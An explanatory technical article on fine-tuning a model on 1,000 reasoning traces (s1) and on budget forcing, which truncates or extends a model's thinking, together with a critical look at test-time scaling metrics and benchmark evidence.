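# Controlling how long a model thinks after supervised fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning traces

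## How a thousand worked examples produce a model that thinks at length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words of it, before it gives an answer. The best-known early examples learned to do this through large-scale reinforcement learning. In January 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) reported a method that used much less compute. It fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 worked examples, after which the model reasoned at length on new problems. It also introduced budget forcing, which controls the length of the working by cutting it short or by making the model continue when it would otherwise stop. Whether longer working obtained this way reliably improves answers is still disputed.

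### Tokens, traces and the delimiter

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The decoding procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of the computation used for an answer.

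A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, which contains its attempts, checks, false starts and corrections, and then writes an answer. The end-of-thinking delimiter marks where the trace ends and the answer begins. The model predicts this delimiter like any other token, and thinking ends when decoding selects it, so no separate component controls how long the model thinks. The number of thinking tokens a model uses without intervention is its natural length. Because the delimiter is only text, whoever runs the model can insert it early or block it when it appears, and budget forcing consists of little more than these two operations.

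### What o1 showed, and what OpenAI kept back

Interest in long traces goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding. The announcement included two plots, which showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising with the compute spent on training and with the compute spent on thinking at test time. The second pattern is called test-time scaling. Both plots showed compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step along the axis multiplied the compute. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the contest problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

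OpenAI published o1's scaling curve but not the model's training method. It also hid the raw traces from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for misbehaviour. Some groups tried to reproduce the results with tree search or teams of cooperating models. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched o1's performance using reinforcement learning over millions of samples and several training stages. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, none of these efforts had openly reproduced the scaling curve, and a pipeline of R1's size is hard for a university group to repeat or analyse. Muennighoff's team therefore looked for the simplest procedure that would give both strong reasoning and test-time scaling.

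OpenAI's figures include both basic ways to use more compute on a problem. The first is sequential scaling, in which o1 thinks longer in a single trace and later steps build on earlier ones. The second is parallel scaling, in which the model produces many answers to the same problem and one is selected. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) split the success of parallel scaling into coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) and how well the aggregation method picks out the right one.

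Budget forcing is sequential. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, note a drawback of this approach. The model can recover from an early misconception only by revising its single line of reasoning, since it has no other attempt to use instead. They also treat accuracy as a function of the compute budget without assuming that accuracy always rises with the budget.

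### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

Supervised distillation trains a student model to imitate traces written by a stronger teacher. For a question x and a target text y, made up of the teacher's trace followed by its answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where π_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to token y_t after seeing the question and all earlier tokens of the target. The loss falls as the student finds each next token of the teacher's text less surprising. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right. The delimiter is one of the tokens, so the student also learns where its teacher tended to stop.

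Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains a model on its own attempts, without supplying traces to copy. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer against the known solution, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based rewards of this kind.

This difference affects how the models learn when to stop. A model trained by reward has stopped thinking too early on some problems and too late on others, and the resulting scores have shaped its training. A distilled model has been trained only on examples of where another model stopped. Findings about one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other.

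According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), developers now rarely use supervised fine-tuning alone and mostly treat it as preparation for reinforcement learning. A small-data model such as s1-32B, which learned to reason at length from about 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning, is therefore best seen as a research tool.

### Building s1K

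Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were mathematics problems from websites. The rest included questions from science olympiads and law-school admission tests, and 182 problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exam in probability. They had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model solve each question and kept its reasoning trace and answer. They removed questions whose wording overlapped with the tests they planned to use.

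Three filters reduced the pool to the 1,000 examples of s1K:

- **Quality.** Dropping failed requests and badly formatted items left 51,581 examples.
- **Difficulty.** Two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempted every question. The team discarded whatever either of them could solve, which left 24,496.
- **Diversity.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject. The team then repeatedly chose a subject at random and drew one question from it, with odds that strongly favoured longer traces.

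The team added another 384 examples more directly because they came from datasets it already trusted. Length was also a criterion here, as problems from one large competition set qualified only if Gemini had solved them correctly with more than 5,600 thinking tokens. The finished set covers 50 subjects and averages about 4,700 tokens per example. The team chose examples partly for long thinking, which helps explain why a model trained on them thinks for a long time.

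An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The team kept the others because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than its results. The difficulty filter probably explains some of the errors, since it kept only questions that two capable models had got wrong.

### Training and testing s1-32B

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning. Training made five passes over s1K in 315 gradient steps and took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. The team computed the loss only on traces and solutions, and set the maximum sequence length high enough that no example was cut off. This limit also affects how long the finished model thinks. The resulting model, s1-32B, has a natural length of roughly 7,000 thinking tokens on hard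 contest problems.

Most of the evidence on budget forcing comes from three benchmarks. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with doctorates in those fields scored 69.7% on it.

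At its natural length, s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, 92.6% on MATH500 and 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The model it started from scored 26.7%, 84.0% and 49.0% on the same benchmarks. These results were respectable for early 2025 but are no longer near the frontier. Even then, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting reached 83.8% on AIME 2024 and 79.7% on GPQA Diamond.

AIME scores need careful interpretation because they can shift between runs even when the model always picks the most probable token. Muennighoff and colleagues, who usually ran each problem once this way, found that changing the batch size or how the software split the model across processors could change the results. Two traces could match for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and then reach different answers.

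### Does the choice of examples matter?

To test their selection, the team trained the same model on other subsets of the pool, capping thinking at about 30,000 tokens in every evaluation. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on s1K, and 36.7% after training on a random thousand of the quality-filtered examples. Training on a thousand examples chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%, the same score as before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%.

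These scores correspond to 11, 15, 8 and 16 problems solved out of 30. The full pool beat s1K by one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20.0 points better. Training on 59 times the data, which took 394 processor-hours, therefore produced no detectable gain, though the experiment cannot show that the two sets are equally good. The evidence for careful selection is stronger in the comparison between s1K and the diversity-only set, whose interval is entirely below zero, from −40.0 to −10.0 points.

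Selection looks less important on the other benchmarks. On MATH500 every version scored between 90.4% and 93.0%, so even a random thousand examples gave most of the improvement over the starting model. On GPQA Diamond the thousand longest traces scored 59.6%, slightly above s1K's 57.6%. The curation of s1K demonstrably helped only with a handful of hard contest problems.

### s1.1 and LIMO

A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, which kept the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. Of R1's solutions, 63.0% were correct, a higher share than Gemini's. At natural length, the new model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and seven more on AIME 2025, a contest held after the original release. The team also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which worked less well than R1's. The choice of teacher evidently matters, but this comparison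 doesn't show how much of the gain came from R1's style of reasoning and how much from its better answers.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar result in *LIMO*. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 and fine-tuned the same Qwen model. Unlike the s1 team, they kept only solutions with correct answers, then selected for clear organisation and frequent self-checking. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. Training the same base model on 100,000 conventional worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection instead lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

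Ye and colleagues measured 16.5%, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model on the same test. Ye's team averaged 16 randomised attempts per problem, while Muennighoff's team ran one deterministic attempt. This difference in protocol may account for much of the gap, which is three problems and about as large as many of the effects reported in this literature.

The scores below are from the s1 team's comparison, all at natural length. The last row is a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 using about 800,000 examples.

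| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 58.3 or 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The s1 paper gives two AIME 2024 scores for the R1 distillation, 72.6% in its main comparison and 58.3% in an appendix. A thousand good traces do almost as well as 800,000 if we use the lower score, but fall well short if we use the higher one. The LIMO scores are for the first version of that model. LIMO-v2, with a new dataset, replaced it in July 2025, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

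### The activation hypothesis

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because pretraining on trillions of tokens of text already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and fine-tuning merely activates the existing ability. Yang (2026), one of the s1 paper's lead authors, argues more strongly in the dissertation *Continually self-improving AI* that fine-tuning teaches the model to lay out its existing ability as an explicit chain of thought. Yang cites the wrong answers in s1K as a sign that the model learns patterns of reasoning rather than correct results.

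The most direct evidence that the effect of fine-tuning examples depends on a model's earlier training comes from LIMO. Ye and colleagues trained two models of the same size and architecture on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data contained more and better mathematics and code, reached 57.1% on AIME 2024, while its predecessor Qwen1.5 reached 10.0%. The experiment does not isolate pretraining, however, because both were chat models whose instruction tuning may also have differed.

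Other studies, reviewed by Yu and colleagues, give mixed support to the idea that fine-tuning only activates abilities a model already has. One obtained substantial gains from ten examples with corrupted content, and another found that scrambling the structure of traces did more damage than corrupting their content. Both results fit activation. But some studies found that supervised fine-tuning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve at all, given many attempts, which is hard to reconcile with it. Activation is probably a fair description of how a thousand examples change a strong mathematical model, but not of fine-tuning in general.

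Yang argues that if the ability is latent, even crude control over how much the model thinks should change its accuracy without further training. Yang also holds that no later training can bring out what pretraining never supplied. If so, extra thinking should not bring it out either.

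## Budget forcing and the measures used to judge it

Budget forcing is the kind of crude control that Yang's argument supports, since it changes only when thinking ends. It either cuts the thinking off at a set number of tokens (truncation) or keeps the model from stopping, usually by adding the word "Wait" (extension).

### The decoding procedure

Whoever runs the model chooses a maximum number of thinking tokens, M, and a number of stops to ignore, K. A minimum number of tokens can take the place of K. The procedure that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced then works like this:

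1. Give the model the question, open the reasoning trace, and set two counters to zero, one for thinking tokens and one for ignored stops.
2. Let the model choose its next token. If it chooses anything other than the end-of-thinking delimiter, add the token to the trace and add one to the token counter.
3. If the token counter has reached M, insert the delimiter, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and go to step 5.
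4. If the model chose the delimiter and the stop counter is below K, discard the delimiter, optionally append "Wait", add one to the stop counter and return to step 2. If the stop counter has reached K, keep the delimiter and go to step 5. If the model chose ordinary text, return to step 2.
5. Let the model write its answer until it ends its reply.

K sets the minimum length of the model's thinking, and M sets the maximum. The procedure only truncates when K is zero, and only extends when M is close to the model's context limit.

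The delimiter in step 3 prompts the model to answer once it reaches the limit. If a program stopped generating there instead, the trace would break off and many questions would get no answer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba reasoning model that is not a small-data model. With a total limit of about 4,000 tokens, forcing an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 8.9 points on AIME, compared with ordinary decoding. A low score under a tight limit can therefore reflect missing answers as much as unfinished reasoning. The optional "Final Answer:" also helps to get an answer, because without it the model may go on reasoning after the delimiter, where the counter no longer applies.

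Extension relies on a language model continuing the text it is given. The delimiter is a likely next token after a sentence that states a conclusion, but appending "Wait" to that sentence makes a doubt, a second reading of the question or a new calculation likely, since these tend to follow the word in reasoning traces. Suppressing the delimiter without adding anything also keeps the model going, but the model then produces its next most probable token, with no added text to make checking more likely.

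Muennighoff and colleagues published a short script that demonstrates extension. It sets M to 32,000, which leaves a little room for the answer within the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, and it ignores one stop. The script lets the model run until it tries to stop, appends "Wait" to the text, and feeds everything back in as a new prompt with the remaining budget. The second pass must produce at least one new token, so the model cannot stop again immediately. The script never inserts the delimiter. If the budget runs out during the second pass, the script lets the model continue from where it was to get the final answer, and the model may just keep thinking. Enforcing a maximum requires adding step 3.

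Other implementations work token by token, without restarting the model. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes one that adjusts token probabilities to favour the delimiter from about 95% of the budget, which gives the model a chance to finish its sentence, and forces the delimiter at the limit. It replaces an early stop with "wait" at most once, and only after the model has written at least five thinking tokens. Two studies that both report using budget forcing may therefore have run different procedures, and the differences could affect accuracy.

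Truncation has since become a standard feature of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM can track the thinking section of each request and force the delimiter when the budget runs out. Theia Vogel had described the extension trick a few weeks before the s1 paper, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out when the paper appeared. Muennighoff's team added the pairing with truncation, a model trained on a small public dataset, and an attempt to measure the effect.

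### One "Wait" and the letters in "raspberry"

The paper illustrates extension with the question "How many r in raspberry?" The model spells the word out letter by letter, concludes that it contains two, and generates the end-of-thinking delimiter. The procedure replaces the delimiter with "Wait". The model then rereads the question, goes through the letters again, and corrects its answer to 3, attributing the mistake to a hasty reading.

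In this example, the model had already written down every letter it needed, and the extra tokens gave it a chance to use them correctly. But the procedure inserts "Wait" whether or not the answer is correct. After a correct answer, the model might have switched to a wrong one. Whether extension helps on average depends on how often each of these things happens, which can't be determined from one transcript. The transcript also came from an earlier version of s1, as Muennighoff and colleagues note beside their code, so the released model may not reproduce it word for word.

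### Control, Scaling and Performance

The team defined three measures to compare budget forcing with other ways of controlling thinking length. All three use a set of evaluation runs, 𝒜, on one benchmark. Each run uses a different amount of test-time compute, a, measured in thinking tokens, and has an accuracy, f(a). Joining the points (a, f(a)) gives a curve of accuracy against compute.

Control is the share of runs whose compute falls within the limits set in advance:

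$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\,(a_{\min} \le a_i \le a_{\max}),$$

where N is the number of runs in 𝒜, a_i is the compute of the i-th run in order from shortest to longest, and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In most of the team's experiments only the upper limit applied.

Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j>i} \frac{f(a_j)-f(a_i)}{a_j-a_i}.$$

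A useful method needs a positive value, and a larger value means that accuracy rises faster for each extra token.

Performance is the best accuracy that any of the runs reached:

$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a).$$

On AIME 2024, budget forcing with s1-32B achieved 100% Control, a Scaling value of 15 and a Performance of 56.7%, based on five runs. Scaling is a slope, probably in percentage points per thousand thinking tokens, since 15 makes little sense in other obvious units. The team preferred budget forcing to the alternatives it tried, which included rejection sampling (drawing traces until one fits the limit) and stating a length in the prompt.

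These three numbers are not equally informative. The 100% for Control follows from the procedure's design, because a program that inserts the delimiter at token M cannot overshoot M. This is an advantage over methods that ask the model to keep to a length, but no experiment was needed to establish it. The score is also little evidence of control over extension, because in the published extension runs the team set how many times the model's attempts to stop were ignored, and the model still determined how many tokens it wrote after each one.

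A weakness of Performance is that it is the maximum of several noisy scores, which tends to be higher than the typical score. Even if extension did not affect accuracy beyond reshuffling which problems the model solved, the best of several extended runs would still quite often beat the single run at natural length.

The Scaling measure has drawn more criticism, partly because other researchers adopted it. Zhang and colleagues list it in their survey as a metric of how well a method turns compute into accuracy. *ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in it. First, it uses only the overall accuracy of each run, so if extra thinking corrects six answers and spoils four, it registers only the net gain of two. Second, when two models' accuracy falls by the same amount, the one that used more extra tokens gets the better score. A drop of 10 points over 1,000 extra tokens gives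 a slope of −10 points per thousand tokens, while the same drop over 5,000 extra tokens gives −2.

Yin's team proposes a replacement, ARISE, that tracks each question separately as the budget rises from t₁ to t₂ tokens. A question that changes from wrong to right adds t₁/t₂ to the score, one that changes from right to wrong subtracts t₂/t₁, and one that stays the same adds zero. The two measures can give opposite results for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, all trained with reinforcement learning, had positive average slopes on AIME and three other benchmarks but negative ARISE scores on all four.

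That disagreement doesn't mean that thinking longer made these models worse overall. When the token count doubles, a newly correct answer adds one half to the score and a newly wrong one subtracts two, so it takes four gains to offset one loss. Random changes therefore lower the score even when accuracy stays level. Yin and colleagues sample each question between three and ten times, but averaging can only reduce this effect, not remove it. Their criticism of the slope is still valid, and it matters particularly for budget forcing because "Wait" acts on right and wrong answers alike.

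### The published curve

The best-known figure in the s1 paper plots accuracy on AIME 2024 against the average number of thinking tokens. The points on its rising line come from two different interventions. For the points on the left, the team truncated the thinking at successively higher limits, and accuracy climbs steeply as the limit rises. For the three points furthest to the right, the team extended the thinking by suppressing the model's stop two, four or six times and appending "Wait" each time. The model's natural thinking length of roughly 7,000 tokens falls between these two groups, and s1-32B scores 50.0% at that length.

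The curve rises much less to the right of that point and has flattened by six suppressed stops. The best score is 56.7%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 57%. Extension adds 6.7 percentage points in total, or 17 problems solved instead of 15, so most of the vertical range in the figure comes from truncation.

Hariri and colleagues give a definition that helps in reading such a figure. If an inference procedure with budget B returns an output ô for a problem x, and U gives that output's score, then the scaling curve is

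$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\big[\,U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\,\big],$$

the expected score over problems x and over any randomness ξ in the procedure. Each point in the s1 figure is an estimate of G(B) from 30 problems, with one deterministic attempt at each. The estimates are good enough to establish the steep part of the curve, where the differences amount to many problems. They are too rough to establish a difference of two. The same team's comparison of training sets could not resolve a one-problem difference, and there is little reason to expect much more precision here.

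Hariri and colleagues also argue that a benchmark score belongs to the whole inference procedure, not to the model's weights alone. For example, the s1-32B model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists a score of 56.7% on AIME 2024 and notes that the model's scores come from ignoring up to four stops. The same weights score 50.0% without intervention. A reader who finds the two figures in separate places could easily take them for scores from different versions of the model.

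### Three claims in one phrase

Researchers who say that a model "exhibits test-time scaling" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The most modest claim is that someone running the model can control how long it thinks. Budget forcing clearly controls the maximum. It controls the minimum more loosely, since a model can respond to "Wait" with a long new attempt or with a few words.

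A stronger claim is that the slope is positive, meaning that accuracy rises with the permitted length. The truncated runs alone support this, and the rise they show is large, but almost any model that works through problems in writing would be expected to show one. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern under a maximum length in every model it examined, including models never fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so each reduction in the limit cuts off some solutions that would have ended correctly. A positive slope of this kind therefore shows that interrupting the model does harm, but not that the model would benefit from more time than it takes on its own.

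The most ambitious claim is extrapolation, meaning that accuracy rises beyond what the model reaches at its natural length. If n is the natural length, the gain is

$$\max_{a>n} f(a) - f(n),$$

which for s1-32B on AIME 2024 is 56.7 − 50.0 = 6.7 points. None of the team's three measures isolates this quantity. Control does not involve accuracy. Scaling averages over pairs of runs on both sides of n, and the steep rise among the short budgets can dominate the average. Performance includes the gain but gives no indication of how high the model would have scored without intervention.

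Extrapolation also matters because, if extra thinking adds accuracy, budget forcing could substitute for more expensive training. Someone with a fixed model could get better answers by using more compute at inference. If extra thinking only restores the accuracy lost to truncation, the method just saves money on easy questions. For this reason, *It's Not That Simple* tests appending "Wait" separately from imposing a maximum length. Appending "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and much of the added text was repetitive.

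Budget forcing can make a model think for longer without improving its results, so longer thinking is not evidence that the extra tokens are useful. *Budget Internalization* trained Qwen3.5-4B further by reinforcement learning under a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens, after which the model no longer gained from larger budgets. The paper then used budget forcing to test whether the model was merely stopping too soon. The model spent more tokens, but its test-time scaling did not return. Because Qwen3.5-4B had been trained by reward to work within a short budget, the result does not carry over directly to s1-32B.

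### The authors' case, and the limits they concede

Muennighoff and colleagues argue for budget forcing largely on the grounds that it requires little. Someone with a finished model can apply it without further training, a reward model to score partial solutions, or a search over alternatives. It enforces a limit on thinking exactly, which a prompt cannot guarantee. It also lets one set of weights cover a wide range of compute and accuracy, so a user can use little compute on a simple question and more on a difficult one. On a hard mathematics contest, they report that it raised the score of a model trained on 1,000 examples from 50% to 57%. That claim passed peer review and appears in the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Anyone with the hardware can check their curve of accuracy against compute, which is not true of OpenAI's curve for o1.

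The team also expects sequential scaling to beat parallel scaling, because independent attempts cannot build on each other's results. To test this, they had the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question 64 times and took majority votes among up to 64 of them. Even with voting, the original model did not match s1-32B. Yang reads this as support for sequential scaling.

The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because s1-32B was fine-tuned on s1K and the voting model was not. Fine-tuning alone had nearly doubled the score on AIME 2024, without any appended "Wait". A fairer test would compare a single extended trace from s1-32B with a vote over several shorter traces from the same model, using the same total number of tokens. s1-32B's lead over o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, is not evidence for extension. The model card lists o1-preview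 at 40.0% on AIME 2024, which s1-32B already exceeded at its natural length.

Accuracy flattens by the sixth time the procedure suppresses the end-of-thinking delimiter. If it suppresses the delimiter too often, the model begins to repeat itself in a loop, which adds tokens but no reasoning. A plausible explanation is that each repetition becomes part of the text the model is continuing and makes further repetition more likely.

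The team suggested varying the inserted phrase, penalising repeated tokens or adding more randomness to decoding. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the first idea by rotating through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait". One of the models was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had distilled on about 800,000 examples and the researchers then trained further with their own method. It outperformed the two comparison models after two, four and six forced continuations, but its accuracy dipped at eight, so varying the phrase did not remove the ceiling, at least for that model.

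The other limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. For s1-32B, the question, trace and answer must together fit within 32,768 tokens, which is four to five times the model's natural length on AIME problems. Truncation never reaches this limit, which Yang gives as one reason why scaling down is more predictable than scaling up. To scale further, Muennighoff and colleagues turned to parallel methods, including a tree search called REBASE, because each trace can have its own window. They ran those experiments with a model trained on an older version of their data, so the results do not directly continue the s1-32B curve.

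## Cutting the thinking short

Truncated runs produce most of the rise in the s1 curve, because a low token limit interrupts the longer solutions. The loss in accuracy depends on how many solutions the limit interrupts and how often the model can still guess the answer.

### Finished answers and forced answers

Suppose a model's natural length on a problem is L tokens and the limit is B. Accuracy at that limit is the share of problems solved within the limit plus the share guessed correctly after the cut:

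$$A(B) = \Pr(L \le B,\ \text{finished answer right}) + \Pr(L > B,\ \text{forced answer right}).$$

In an invented contest of 30 problems, ten need up to 2,000 tokens of thinking, and the model gets nine of them right. Another ten need between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and it gets six right. The last ten need more than 6,000, and it gets three right. Without a limit, it solves 18 of the 30, or 60%. When a limit cuts it off, it has to guess, and one guess in ten is right. A limit of 2,000 tokens therefore gives nine solved problems and two correct guesses, or 36.7%. A limit of 6,000 gives 15 solved problems and one correct guess, or 53.3%. On a plot, this rise looks like test-time scaling, but the highest point is only the model's normal score without a limit.

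The accuracy lost to a limit is

$$A(\infty) - A(B) = \Pr(L > B)\,(c_B - g_B),$$

where c_B is the share of interrupted problems that the model would have got right if it had finished, and g_B is the share it gets right when forced to answer. In the example, a limit of 2,000 tokens interrupts two-thirds of the problems. The model would have solved 45% of these and guesses 10%, so the limit costs 23.3 points.

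The curve therefore rises towards the natural length whenever finishing a trace gives better answers than guessing early, which is usually the case. Cutting a trace does not lower accuracy if it has already reached its final answer, and can only help if it is stuck in a loop that would never end. s1-32B produces a few such loops, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that a limit of around 30,000 tokens slightly improved its scores because it made the model give a best guess when it was stuck. The scores rose by about two questions on each benchmark, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500 and from 56.6% to 57.6% on GPQA Diamond.

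### The same curve without long-trace training

In *It's Not That Simple*, Guojun Wu imposed limits on four models and tested them on AIME 2024. Two were s1-32B and DeepSeek-V3, a large general model that Wu counts as distilled from long reasoning traces. The other two were Qwen2.5 chat models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, neither trained on long traces. Muennighoff's team made s1-32B by fine-tuning the smaller Qwen2.5 model, so comparing those two models shows what the fine-tuning changed.

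For each model, Wu chose a highest limit that fewer than 10% of its outputs exceeded, then lowered it, mostly by halving. The limits ran from 8,000 tokens down to 500 for s1-32B, and from 1,024 down to 256 for the smaller Qwen model. Accuracy rose with the limit in all four models. The smaller Qwen model did poorly on AIME even at its highest limit, but its curve had the same shape. Wu concludes that the pattern requires neither training on long traces nor strong reasoning.

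The two Qwen models started to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what a solution needed, but s1-32B could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output. Wu attributes this to redundancy, since a long trace often reaches the right answer early and then checks it or solves the problem again. In terms of the formula, forced answers from such a trace are nearly as accurate as finished ones unless the cut is severe.

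Fine-tuning moved the curve's rise from hundreds of tokens to thousands and raised the accuracy at the top. These are real gains, but the original model's curve already sloped upward.

Wu interrupted the models' reasoning in two different ways, which weakens the experiment. For s1-32B, Wu used published outputs in which the end-of-thinking delimiter had closed the trace. The other models kept reasoning when Wu added a hint or an instruction to the end of their output, so Wu replaced the system prompt with one that demanded an answer without any reasoning. Comparing how steep the curves are would therefore mean little. Their shared upward direction is easier to trust, because the formula predicts it for both kinds of interruption.

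### How one severe cut can dominate the slope

The s1 paper reports one set of truncated runs in enough detail to show how strongly a very low limit affects the Scaling measure, which is the average slope over all pairs of runs. The model was a variant of s1-32B, also fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but with a length instruction such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens" in each training prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on AIME 2024 with five limits, first without enforcing them and then by inserting the delimiter when the model reached the limit.

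| Stated limit | Average thinking tokens when forced | Score without forcing | Score with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4,096 | 4,031 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 8,192 | 5,664 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 16,384 | 6,330 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Between the two shortest forced runs, accuracy rises by 26.7 points over 1,024 tokens, or about 26 points per thousand tokens. The average slope across all ten pairs of the five runs is about 6.7. Without the 1,024-token run, six pairs remain and their average slope is about 3.0, so including that one run with a very low limit more than doubles the average.

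These figures are calculated from the published table. The paper gives a Scaling value of 13 for the same set-up, without a unit. That is roughly twice what its formula gives in points per thousand tokens, so the printed values may use a different unit or averaging method. The printed values are safer for ranking methods within the paper than as rates of improvement.

Truncation explains little of the remaining slope of 3.0. More than half of it comes from the last two runs, which differ by two problems solved and 666 tokens, giving a slope of 10. The model got the same two scores without forcing, so the limit cannot have caused the difference. Forcing changed the score only at the 1,024-token setting, where the number of problems solved fell from eight to one.

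The run with a 2,048-token limit is perhaps the most informative. Its average trace length equals the limit, so the program interrupted all 30 traces. The model still solved nine problems, as many as it did without a limit, when it used more than 7,000 tokens. With only one attempt at each of 30 problems, it could have gained some problems and lost others between the two runs. But the result fits Wu's observation that a model fine-tuned on little data can lose much of its trace before its accuracy collapses.

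### What a forced answer is worth

Under ordinary decoding, a response that hits the limit gets no credit, so comparing ordinary decoding with forced answering separates the two terms of the formula. *Budget Internalization* comes close to this comparison for Qwen3.5-4B as Alibaba released it. When a response ran out of tokens, the researchers forced an answer of up to 120 more tokens on AIME and 16 on GPQA Diamond. The total limit was the same in both conditions. The AIME scores combine the 2024 and 2025 contests.

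| Limit (thousands of tokens) | AIME, finished in time | AIME, with forced answers | GPQA, finished in time | GPQA, with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 21.7 | 31.3 | 66.8 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 45.6 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 |

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, nearly all the accuracy on both benchmarks comes from forced answers, but they add far more on GPQA Diamond than on AIME, partly because a guess is more likely to be right. GPQA questions have four options, and the limit interrupted about 96% of responses, so blind guessing would have added roughly 24 points. Forced answers added 56.2 points, so about 32 came from the reasoning done before the cut. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so guessing adds almost nothing. The limit interrupted every AIME response, and only about 9% of the forced answers were right.

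For someone who pays by the token, a limit of 4,000 tokens is attractive on GPQA. Qwen3.5-4B reached 78.3% on that benchmark with a limit of 64,000 tokens, using about 11,150 tokens per question. With a limit of 4,000 and forced answers, it kept roughly three-quarters of that accuracy while using a little over a third of the tokens. The same limit would be a poor choice on AIME, where accuracy with forced answers fell from 79.4% at 64,000 tokens to 9.4% at 4,000.

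Forcing an answer can help even when the token limit is high. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 45% of responses were still unfinished at 64,000 tokens, and forcing answers raised accuracy from 44.4% to 54.3%. A model that often fails to finish gains from truncation for the same reason that s1-32B gained from the 30,000-token limit.

### Truncation as a way to control cost

Developers have adopted truncation mainly for this kind of saving. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "thinking budget" that users can set for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When the thinking reaches the chosen length, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must now answer from its thinking so far, and then inserts the delimiter.

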